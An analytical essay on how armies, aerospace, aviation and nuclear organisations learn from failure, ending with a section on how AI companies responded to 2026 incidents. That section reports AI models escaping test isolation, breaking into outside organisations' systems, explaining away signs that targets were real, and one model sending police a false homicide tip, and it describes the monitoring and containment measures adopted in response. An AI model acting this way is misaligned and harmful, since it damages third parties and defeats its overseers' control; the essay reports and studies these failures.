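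Rosen's peacetime cases each took decades: American amphibious landings from 1905 to 1940, aircraft carriers from 1918 to 1943, and helicopter-borne troops from 1944 to 1965. The carriers illustrate the mechanism well, because a 1926 law reserved their command for naval aviators, so a young pilot could hope to command a large warship. Congress passed that law, so politicians helped even in this case.

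*Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes a disagreement between Posen and Rosen about the effect of defeat. Posen argued that a recent failure makes a stubborn organisation more likely to change. Rosen argued that failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for change. He also found that tight budgets did not make innovation harder and that civilians had little influence on it.

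Rosen thought that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime, because armies at war are too rushed and too afraid of risk. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) reopened that question in August, and the war in Ukraine is the obvious counter-example. Cheap interceptor drones and small assault teams became normal there within about three years. But the Russian manuals are still provisional, and nobody knows whether officers who made their names with drones will keep being promoted after the war. If they aren't, Rosen will have been largely right.

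His theory explains how a general gets a new doctrine adopted better than it explains why the general decided the old one was wrong. It also leaves open whether the new doctrine is any good.

Nielsen thinks the US Army's recovery after Vietnam needs a different explanation, because the army's main task, fighting another regular army, stayed the same. She credits the Training and Doctrine Command, which could change manuals, training, units and equipment together. The reforms took about two decades, and she suggests a stable mission and resources helped.

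### Avant: one master or two

Deborah Avant argues that the British army adjusted to colonial and guerrilla wars more readily than the American army because of who controls each one. A single cabinet controls the British army, so officers who want to advance learn to do what the cabinet wants. The president and Congress share control of the American army and often disagree, so the army can appeal to one against the other and is freer to follow its own idea of its job. Her argument implies that the American army will be slower to change when civilians want it to fight a different kind of war.

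Vietnam is her best evidence. President Kennedy wanted an army that could fight guerrillas, but its methods hardly changed. In Malaya, by contrast, the British army came to rely on small patrols and worked closely with the police.

The strongest counter-example to Avant's argument is the same British army a few years earlier. Between the wars, cabinets wanted to stay out of another major land war in Europe and expected the army to police the empire, but the general staff kept preparing for a European war and resisted special training for small wars. Gallo's comparison of the US Army and the Marines is also a problem for Avant, since both answered to the same divided government but changed at different rates.

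### Zisk: watching the other side

In Kimberly Zisk's account, officers' job is to worry about a particular foreign rival, so they read its manuals and watch its exercises. When the rival adopts a doctrine that could defeat their plans, they revise their own doctrine. Arguments among officers, politicians and civilian experts determine the form of the revision.

Kimberly Marten Zisk's *Engaging the Enemy* studies the Soviet army between 1955 and 1991. The army reacted to three Western changes: the 1960s strategy of fighting with conventional weapons before using nuclear ones, American plans in the 1970s for limited nuclear strikes, and NATO's plan in the 1980s to attack the later waves of a Soviet advance. The NATO plan closely resembled the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine, which was a response to Soviet plans. Each side was therefore changing its doctrine in response to the other, though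 neither had lost a battle to it.

But armies often watch a rival closely and change little. The French army, for example, made few changes in the eight months it had to study how Germany had beaten Poland. Zisk could fairly reply that eight months is a short time to retrain an army, so France is stronger evidence against the claim that armies react quickly than against her whole argument.

### Kier: what officers take for granted

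Elizabeth Kier argued that the same facts lead to different doctrines in armies with different cultures. Politicians decide how to organise the army, often with domestic politics in mind. Officers then decide what an army of that kind can do, based on beliefs they rarely examine.

Her main case is France. The French left feared that a long-serving professional army might turn on the republic, and in 1928 parliament cut conscription to one year. French officers assumed that one-year conscripts could hold a line under close control but not carry out a fast attack. They could have tried training the conscripts differently, but because of this belief they chose a cautious doctrine.

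The order of events counts against her argument. Pétain's manual came out in 1921, seven years before the law, so the short term of service may have made French doctrine more rigid but can't have been its origin.

Isaacson and colleagues left culture out of their tests because they thought it had little predictive power. That seems too harsh, but cultural explanations do have a weakness. Scholars have used culture to explain why the French and British armies failed to change, and Williamson Murray used it to explain why the German army kept learning. An explanation that covers both results is useful only if scholars describe the culture before they know what the army did.

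### What researchers have added since 2006

Griffin describes a boom in studies of change from below, helped by Western armies that gave researchers access during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He thinks the field has become richer but more confused, because scholars have borrowed sometimes conflicting theories from several disciplines.

When soldiers in the field solve a problem well, their army comes under less pressure to change, a result from this work that helps to explain Dyson's adaptation trap. Sergio Catignani found signs of this among British units in Afghanistan. Nina Kollars found that informal networks of American soldiers, such as those who built their own armoured lorries, could deal with the immediate threat without leaving anything permanent behind. A badly beaten army may therefore learn more than one whose soldiers kept finding ways round a bad doctrine.

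Griffin also warns that an army which succeeds in blaming outsiders may fail to learn what it should. After Iraq and Afghanistan, people in the military first blamed the civilians' strategy. This complicates the theory of blame, in which an army that escapes criticism gains more say over reform, because the army may gain that say just when it has least reason to examine itself.

The definition of innovation has also changed. Grissom noted in his survey that scholars in practice studied only changes that made armies better. Inkstick's *Unmaking Modern Strategy Part I* reports that a 2022 article by Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck redefined innovation to cover changes meant to increase military power, so a change can count even if it fails.

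### A new doctrine can be worse than the old one

That wider definition is needed because an army can rethink everything and end up weaker. Posen wrote in 1984 that innovation is not good in itself. Rosen looked for bad innovations in the American forces and reported finding no clear case. Kendrick Kuo, of the US Naval War College, thinks there are several, and his dissertation, *Military Magic*, offers a theory of when they happen.

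Kuo uses the term "wicked mismatch" for the position of a service whose commitments are growing while its money and manpower shrink. Its leaders could ask the government to drop some commitments or to pay for them, but either is politically painful, so a new method that promises to do more with less is very attractive. Because money is short, they fund the new method by running down the older forces. If it disappoints in battle, the service can no longer fall back on its old skills. A service with only half of the problem, more work or less money, can experiment slowly and keep what it already does well.

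Kuo's main example is British armour. After 1918 the army had to garrison an empire covering about a quarter of the world's land, deal with a rebellion in Ireland and be ready to uphold the borders of western Europe. Within two years it shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000, and in the mid-1920s its budget fell by another quarter. Kuo quotes one chief of the general staff calling his whole term "a struggle for existence".

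Two officers, J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, argued that fast tanks could win battles almost alone, with the infantry and artillery following to occupy the ground. They also expected tanks to be cheaper, because a mechanised division would be worth at least four ordinary ones, and better at policing the empire.

The army tested the idea, and the tests went badly. In 1927 an experimental mechanised force had to take high ground, but an infantry division got there first by marching overnight. In 1928 a similar force fought an infantry division to a stalemate. In 1934 a larger force had three days to break through and destroy the enemy's supply and command centres, but its opponents trapped it with mines and anti-tank guns.

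Supporters of the tank explained away the result of each exercise. Liddell Hart complained that the flags representing anti-tank guns were "cheap to provide and easy to wave", whereas real guns were expensive. In 1934 the Royal Tank Corps blamed the commander. The army's last armoured division before the Second World War had one infantry battalion, but by the middle of the war four were standard.

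### The desert, 1941–42

German troops under Erwin Rommel landed in Libya in February 1941. For the next sixteen months the British usually had more tanks, guns and infantry at the start of a battle but usually lost. Two attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed in May and June. A third succeeded at the end of the year, but the British lost many tanks. In June 1942 Rommel took Tobruk and chased the British into Egypt.

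British tanks were losing to German anti-tank guns. Rommel pushed the guns well forward and drew the British armour onto them, saving his own tanks to attack supply columns and infantry. Artillery could keep the gunners down while infantry found and cleared them, a remedy familiar from 1918. But the armoured brigades had not practised this, and their artillery and infantry were usually behind them. General Claude Auchinleck, who commanded in the Middle East, complained of the idea that the armoured corps was "an army within an army".

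In July 1942 the British began to concentrate their artillery and keep their tanks in cover until the Germans attacked. After stopping Rommel twice, the army spent nearly two months rehearsing under General Bernard Montgomery. Its attack at El Alamein in October looked much like a battle of 1918. The artillery heavily bombarded the enemy's guns, and the infantry advanced behind a moving curtain of shellfire. Montgomery had told his medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties, and the army suffered 13,110 in twelve days.

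Kuo draws a comparison with Germany, which had a much simpler job. Its army prepared to fight Poland and France, and its leaders expected to rearm sooner or later. They considered two radical schemes, a small elite striking force and a guerrilla war against invaders, and dropped both after finding them unworkable. They then added tanks to the infantry and artillery methods they already had.

The case against Fuller's tanks is strong, but at El Alamein Montgomery also had roughly twice as many men and tanks as Rommel, better American tanks, control of the air and an enemy short of fuel. Kuo rightly replies that the British had also lost battles in which they outnumbered the Germans, but their advantage in October was much bigger.

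Kuo's view that the German army had the milder problem is harder to accept. In the 1920s it had 100,000 men and no legal tanks, with France on one side and Poland on the other, which looks at least as bad as the British position. Kuo classes the problem as mild because German officers expected to rearm, so his classification depends on what they believed. He also says the German case illustrates the theory but does not test it directly.

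The theory doesn't explain all of Britain's defeats either, such as the loss of Malaya in 1942, where the British army had no tanks. The army also seems to have had two doctrines at once, a sensible one in its field manuals and a radical one that shaped the armoured units.

The dissertation adds two American comparisons, between the navy and the air force before the Korean War and between two army reorganisations of the 1950s and 1960s, but the theory still rests on a handful of cases. It has an uncomfortable implication for defeated countries, which often have to do the same work with less money. The US Army partly avoided this problem after Vietnam by no longer preparing for one kind of war. That decision left it unprepared for Iraq in 2003, but may also have kept its conventional reforms affordable.

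British tank doctrine does well on two of the three tests for judging a reform without hindsight. It addressed a diagnosed problem, the stalemate of the trenches, and it made the army give up things it valued. It also lasted until the war, but it lacked a trial whose result could change anyone's mind.

### The explanations against the cases

The table includes only the first five explanations, because Kuo's is about whether a change in doctrine helps, not whether an army makes one. The verdicts are judgements, and a specialist could dispute several of them.

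| Case | Posen: threats and politicians | Rosen: generals and careers | Avant: who controls the army | Zisk: a rival's doctrine | Kier: culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia after 1806: new doctrine | Fits: the king backed a dissenter | Fits: commissions opened to commoners | Fits: one king in control | Fits: answered French tactics | Against: officers' habits gave way |
| Germany after 1918: new doctrine | Partly: threat, but no push from politicians | Fits: Seeckt promoted staff officers | Unclear | Partly: mainly studied its own war | Fits: a habit of self-criticism |
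| France after 1918: new doctrine, then none | Partly: politicians stayed out, despite the German threat | Fits: de Gaulle's promotion stalled | Unclear | Against: little response to Poland | Partly: the manual came before the short service |
| Britain after 1918: sound manuals, radical tanks | Partly: little pressure from the cabinet | Partly: tank officers had sponsors and a corps | Against: staff prepared for the war it preferred | Against: little attention to German methods | Disputed |
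| United States after Vietnam: new doctrine for Europe only | Against: officers led | Fits: new schools and command boards | Fits: army chose its own war | Fits: aimed at Soviet waves | Fits: guerrilla war did not suit the army's idea of itself |
| Israel after 1973: bigger army, similar doctrine | Fits: cabinet too weak to insist | Fits: critics' careers suffered | Partly: one cabinet, but divided | Partly: answered missiles with new tactics | Fits: faith in attack survived |

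Rosen's theory fits the cases best, but partly because it is easy to satisfy. There will always be a general who wanted the change in an army that reformed, or a colonel who wanted it and failed in an army that didn't. Kier's theory has a similar weakness, since it is rarely hard to find a belief that matches what an army did. Posen's and Zisk's theories are easier to prove wrong, so their successes count for more. Posen, Kier and Kuo also built their theories on some of these cases, so the cases are poor independent tests of those theories.

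Isaacson and colleagues tested the theories on new cases: Israel from 1948 to 1982, North Vietnam from 1965 to 1970, and the war between Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s. They found that innovation was more likely where a state faced a serious threat or wanted to change its borders, where its society was cohesive, and where senior officers championed new ideas and reformers could win promotion. They listed recent failure only as something that might help. But all three were cases of successful innovation, so the study cannot show whether armies that failed to change had the same advantages.

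The picture that comes out of all this is untidy, and the evidence is better on what produces change than on what produces change that fits the next war. With that limit in mind, these conditions favour a fitting reform:

- Senior officers want the change and promote the people who practise it: well supported. It appears in nearly every successful case, but it also appears in British armour, so it helps bad ideas as well as good ones.
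- Training, units and promotion change along with the manual: well supported. Germany and the United States did this, while Britain had good manuals and little training to match.
- The army holds trials that its favourite idea can fail, and keeps its old skills until the new method has passed: well supported, though by few cases. The German and British tank forces are the clearest contrast.
- The army faces a definite threat and has one main job: disputed. Gallo's evidence favours it, but France in the 1930s had both and its doctrine barely moved.
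- Politicians press for change and find officers to carry it out: disputed. It worked for British air defence, but Seeckt's Germany and the US Army managed without it.
- The army's culture allows junior people to report failure: disputed. The idea is plausible, but researchers have too often identified the culture from the result.
- Money and manpower roughly match the army's commitments: weak. Kuo's theory makes sense of British armour, but few people have tested it elsewhere.
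- The army has just lost: weak. Losers reformed more than winners in Accorsi's data, but that comparison covers reforms of every kind, and few of them touched doctrine.

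## Do companies and public agencies learn from accidents?

Armies lose wars too rarely for researchers to measure with much confidence what they learn from defeat. Rockets and airliners fail often enough, and investigators record the failures consistently enough, for researchers to check whether an organisation performs better after a failure than before it. Organisations often seem to improve, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it first looked, and the improvement tends to fade.

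### Rocket launches

*Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, estimates how the chance of a failed space launch depends on an organisation's past successes and failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covers more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, but they learned little from successes. After a year, an organisation still had 89 per cent of what it had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what it had learned from a success. If it kept forgetting at the same rate, about half of what it had learned from a failure would be gone after six years.

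These figures depend on a common statistical method that can find learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the method on an invented record of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing regardless of earlier results. The method still estimated that past failures made later failures less likely and that past successes made them more likely.

The mistake comes from how the method counts past successes and failures. Split the record into stretches that each end in a failure. Within a stretch, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises with every attempt. The only failure comes at the end, when the number of successes is highest, so the calculation finds that failure is more likely after many successes. But the true failure rate never rises, so the calculation compensates by estimating that each past failure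 lowers the risk. A second problem makes such results look statistically significant far too often.

The paper lists the launch study among those that used this method, but does not claim to refute it, because the extra factors included in a real study may reduce the error. It then analyses more than 111,000 American liver transplants. The usual method found "learning" in the real records, but only about half as much as it found when the researchers assigned the deaths at random. A safer method used only whether the previous transplant patient at the same hospital had died within a day. After such a death, the next patient was about two-thirds more likely to die within a day, although the estimate is very uncertain.

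That is a demanding test. After a failure, a rocket maker may stop flying for months while engineers rebuild a part. A transplant team may operate again the same week, and some patients die even when nobody made a mistake. So the transplants don't show that rocket makers learn nothing, but the invented data are a good reason not to rely on the exact figures of 89 and 34 per cent.

Newer work on launches supports parts of the original finding. Desai and Madsen (2022), in *Take Your Time?*, extended the record to 2017 and found that organisations generally learn more when they launch at a faster pace, but do better to slow down after a failure. The same pair studied the same industry in the original work, so this is not an independent check. Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026), in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, model American rocket makers whose know-how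 grows with each launch and can fade. They chose the rate of fading instead of estimating it, so their model cannot confirm that organisations forget.

### Airlines learn more from varied accidents

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied which accidents airlines learn most from. They used all 1,346 accidents and serious incidents that 310 American airlines had between 1983 and 1997. Two coders read the official report on each one and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error or poor maintenance.

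The researchers then scored how varied the causes of each airline's accidents had been over the previous three years, giving more weight to recent events. The score is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of causes in each category. An airline whose accidents all had the same cause scores 0, while one with four causes in four different categories scores 1.39 before the weighting for recency.

Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. Airlines averaged about four accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, and an increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across an airline's accidents went with about 1.7 fewer. Variety of causes within single accidents also helped, but less.

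An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how varied accidents can help an airline learn. One of the airline's pilots took off without having his plane de-iced, and it crashed. Within a year, mechanics on another plane forgot to replace the engine drive covers, and both engines lost their oil in flight. After either event alone, the airline could have just sacked somebody. Because the two were so different, managers looked for a connection and found that the airline had been pushing everybody to leave on time. Airlines with varied accidents also had fewer pilot errors later, which fits this explanation, though the pilots themselves may simply have learned more from the variety.

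The effect did not appear at the large major airlines, where accident and incident rates fell with the experience of the whole industry instead. These airlines also had less room to improve, with fewer than 1.2 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against 8.8 at the medium-sized regional airlines.

Some of the result may be chance. One accident can give a very small airline a high accident rate, and its next year will probably look better even if it learned nothing. Haunschild and Sullivan reply that if luck explained the improvement, repeated accidents of one type should also have been followed by fewer of that type. They found that pattern only for accidents with a single cause. It is also hard to separate the variety of accidents from their number, because an airline that has had many accidents will usually have had many kinds.

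### When there is only one accident, or none

Most organisations that fear a disaster have never had one. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, described two ways they can still learn. They can get more out of a single event by having many people with different backgrounds examine it in detail, or they can study or simulate events that nearly happened.

Both methods have drawbacks. People have to agree on what an event meant before they can act together, but they may agree on the wrong explanation. March and colleagues do not promise that either method will produce true conclusions. Still, learning only from accidents is worse for an industry that has become very safe, because airlines that do so have less to learn from as accidents become rarer (Flight Safety Foundation, 2022).

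Organisations can study near misses, events that could have ended badly but did not, instead of accidents. But the same near miss can suggest that a system is dangerous, because it nearly failed, or that it is safe, because it did not fail. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that in one month aircraft on the ground at Atlanta came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times. Memphis had 5 such events, but its rate was nearly four times as high because it had much less traffic. A high rate may mean that an airport is heading for a collision or that its controllers are very good at moving planes close together, and the count alone does not show which.

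In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) examined whether American airlines became safer after accidents and near misses between 1990 and 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses in which the danger was not obvious, though these could have revealed risks they did not already know about.

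In March 2000, the pilots of a Southwest Airlines flight to Burbank, California, came in steeply and much too fast. Earlier landings of this kind had looked like successes, but this time the plane ran off the end of the short runway, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA had years of near misses before it lost its first space shuttle, and more years of them before it lost its second.

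Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters because the rubber rings that sealed the joint had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had first found a damaged ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they worked out how much of a ring could burn away before the joint leaked, and approved the next flight. Worse damage followed, and each time they found reasons to accept it. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers attacked the advice because the data behind it were patchy, and the company's managers withdrew it.

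The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. People accept a small departure from their own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Vaughan concluded from the records that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people had assumed that they knowingly broke them to keep to the launch schedule. In her view, the schedule had influenced the managers less directly, by shaping what seemed reasonable. If she is right, punishing rule-breakers would have achieved little.

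After the Challenger accident, President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, and NASA did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months. It redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters. It set up a safety office whose head reported to the head of the agency, and moved management of the shuttle programme from Houston to its headquarters in Washington. It also planned fewer flights and gave up most of its business launching commercial satellites.

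These changes addressed the causes the commission had identified, and some required NASA to give up things it valued, but they did not last. In 1996 NASA returned control of the shuttle to Houston and began handing much of the daily work to a single contractor. The shuttle workforce fell by about 40 per cent between 1993 and 2002. Many safety staff relied on funding from the programme they were supposed to check, a weakness they shared with Israel's dissenting analysts after 1973.

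NASA flew 87 missions safely after Challenger. On most of them, insulating foam fell off the large fuel tank, although the original design rules did not allow anything to come off it and hit the shuttle. Engineers came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights. In October 2002 a piece of foam struck a booster on the shuttle Atlantis, and according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), hardly anybody followed it up.

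Three months later, a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

After the Columbia accident, strategy+business reports, investigators went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and made 29 recommendations. The board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, found that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had, and that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan worked with the board, so its report is not independent support for her theory. Investigators who know the outcome also find warnings more easily than the people who had to pick them out from hundreds of other problems.

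In Argyris's terms, NASA's single-loop learning after Challenger worked well, since the redesigned joint never failed again. The double-loop lesson was that a known fault is not safe just because shuttles keep returning intact. Engineers had learned this about the O-rings but did not apply it to foam. Haunschild and Sullivan found that varied accidents push people to look for what the accidents have in common, but NASA had only one accident to learn from until it lost Columbia in 2003.

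NASA then required crews to inspect the shuttle's heat shield in orbit and set up an engineering centre outside the shuttle programme. On the next flight, in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off but missed the shuttle. NASA treated this near miss as a failure and waited a year before flying again, probably because everyone now knew that foam could destroy a shuttle. It retired the shuttles in 2011 without losing another crew.

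### How companies forget

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed a general theory from NASA's two accidents. A serious error makes managers pay more attention to safety, which leaves less for innovation or efficiency. As time passes, they shift their attention back to those goals, until the neglect of safety leads to another serious error.

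UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a study of 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004. Of these, 48 had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug. Afterwards they applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on clinical trials, but this caution declined over time. The researchers blame staff turnover, new bosses, reorganisations, impatient investors and long periods in which nothing went wrong. Polidoro, one of the researchers, said that no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and its other goals.

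Patents and articles are indirect measures of what managers care about. Regulators often demand more trials after a drug goes wrong, so some of the caution may have been compulsory. Eight years is also a short time to observe a cycle that took seventeen years at NASA. The study is stronger evidence that attention to safety fades than that this causes the next accident.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The plant released little radiation, but more than 100,000 people left the area.

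The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, and they noticed in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos urging it to warn the other plants, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. Like the foam strike on Atlantis, the event had ended well, which made it easy to ignore.

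After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and university president, put much of the blame on the attitudes of the industry and its regulator. Before the end of that year, the electricity companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. The companies set up this body on their own initiative, whereas reform after a disaster often comes from governments passing new laws.

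The institute wrote standards for running a plant and sent teams to check them about every two years. The teams included experienced staff from other companies. The institute graded each plant and kept the grades from the public, but the chief executives heard at their annual meeting how their plants compared. A bad grade could also raise a company's insurance costs. The institute collected fault reports from every plant and circulated the lessons, and from 1985 its training academy accredited the companies' courses, all of which would count as doctrinal reform in an army.

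The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, described the companies as hostages of each other. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and Congress against every nuclear plant in the country. A well-run company therefore had a selfish reason to help a badly run one. Most companies were also regional monopolies, so helping another plant did not mean helping a competitor.

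Peer pressure worked slowly on a company that ignored it. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees thought the institute depended on the backing of a regulator, which had powers that other companies lacked.

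Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, and plants ran for far more of the year. It is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved, because the federal regulator had also tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at the plants, and companies earned more from a reactor that ran without interruption. Both the institute and the regulator also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid. Less than a centimetre of steel was left to hold in the pressure.

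### Why it is harder for armies

The American airlines in Haunschild and Sullivan's study together had about 90 accidents and serious incidents a year, more than all the cases in Accorsi's study of post-war reform. Armies can get some of this experience from realistic exercises. A US battalion at the desert training base in California could lose several mock battles in a few weeks. March and colleagues recommend this kind of simulation, although an exercise can only include dangers its designers have thought of.

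Airlines also have better records than armies. Independent federal investigators examine airline accidents and publish the causes in a standard form, and airlines have schemes for reporting smaller problems. Armies often investigate themselves, keep the results secret and argue for decades about why they lost. The problem they study can also change, because an enemy who has won with one method may choose another, while a physical cause such as rubber stiffening in the cold stays the same.

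Armies differ most from the nuclear companies in how one member's failure affects the others. A defeat usually helps the loser's rivals, and even within one country it can give the air force an argument for taking money from the army. Allies come closest to the nuclear companies' dependence on one another, because when one country's division collapses, its neighbours have to fill the gap. NATO members assess one another's forces, but a government whose troops do badly faces no penalty comparable to losing an operating licence.

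Most accident studies count an organisation as having learned when its accident rate falls, but a better seal or a new warning light can lower the rate without anyone rethinking how the organisation works. By that measure, NASA would have counted as having learned from Challenger for the 87 flights before it lost Columbia.

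## What did AI companies change after the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These were *AI incidents*, events in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm or has unauthorised effects in the world. AI companies have disclosed too few incidents for researchers to study them statistically, as they can with airlines, and the companies' responses are only months old. Researchers can therefore only judge these responses as reforms still under way, by whether each change addresses the diagnosed cause, makes the company give up something it values, and lasts.

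### Tests without safeguards

A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI model can do. Companies run these tests before release to decide how much protection a model needs. In a typical cybersecurity evaluation, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Models sold to the public come with safeguards, such as *classifiers*, which are separate programs that watch a session and block dangerous requests. Testers switch off or weaken these safeguards to measure what the model itself can do, and usually rely instead on isolating the test system from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this is safe only if the isolation works.

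OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during evaluations, and on 9 September it added a fourth case, from January. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. On 9 October Anthropic described further unintended actions. In one, a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

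OpenAI and Anthropic both described the summer's events as *warning shots*, incidents bad enough to alarm people but not so bad that a response comes too late. Meta and Google also confirmed that some of their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic because they published long accounts of what they changed. Companies willing to publish such accounts may also be the ones that changed most, so they are a doubtful guide to the rest of the industry.

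### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents by the next day. The American officers in Sterling's study who watched foreign wars were much slower to apply what they saw. But Anthropic had an easier job, because it already had the records of 141,006 test runs and searching them did not require anyone to give up a programme or a career.

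On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the test environment, had left a connection open. Anthropic said the models had therefore mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. It took some comfort from its newest model, which had stopped after recognising that its target was real.

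By 31 August Anthropic also blamed the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, because the claim relied on the models' own written reasoning. Its researchers had since restarted the models at various points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 usually carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model had stopped during its incident, but this now looked like luck because it continued its attack in most of the reruns.

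Raveh's warning about biased diagnosis applies to companies too. A bad setting in a contractor's system is a convenient cause for an AI company, because it is easy to fix and requires no change to the product. Within six weeks, Anthropic publicly shifted its explanation to a cause inside its own product. The September account still includes reassuring findings, such as that newer models behave better, and it comes from the company that sells those models. But the researchers also reported results that embarrassed the company, which makes the account easier to trust.

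### The changes that came before the incidents

Anthropic had already made large changes that spring, before it knew about any of these incidents. In early April its security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work. The same month, Anthropic also froze changes to the tasks on which it trains models. The freeze lasted about a month, and reviewers found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

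So a company can change a great deal without a public failure, as Zisk's and Gallo's work on military threats would suggest. The spring effort also shows the limits of acting on a forecast. Anthropic strengthened the systems that held its customers' data and its model *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, but later admitted that it had missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran. The evaluations had seemed low-risk because the test systems held no secrets and the targets were fictional.

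### Containment and monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic quickly improved how they isolate their test systems. The plan in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes more isolated environments, tighter limits on internet access and continuous simulated attacks on the company's own defences. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and set its models to look for weaknesses in it. These measures address an obvious cause, but they improve an existing practice rather than introduce a new one, because both companies already tried to isolate their tests.

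Monitoring changed more. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It has since built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI had monitored many training runs but not the evaluations in which the incident occurred. It now monitors all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which its stronger models use software tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers, which is a real sacrifice because AI companies compete fiercely for computing power.

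OpenAI also changed how staff respond to alarms. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This addresses a failure the company had identified in itself. An internal team had noticed signs of trouble in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to suspicious activity by the models, but staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

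OpenAI's new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas before Challenger's last launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop. The rule will only work if staff are reluctant to declare an alarm false, but they have a reason to dismiss one that would pause an expensive run. In Anthropic's training work, reviewers have already wrongly dismissed some of the faulty tasks that its monitors flagged.

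Anthropic also wrote a set of practices and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to them. Before every evaluation, testers should check that the test environment is isolated and confirm that the task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for another way to succeed. They should also tell the model which systems it may touch, and watch each run live. Anthropic says it follows these practices too. This is the closest either company has come to a new field manual, and it changes how the work is done.

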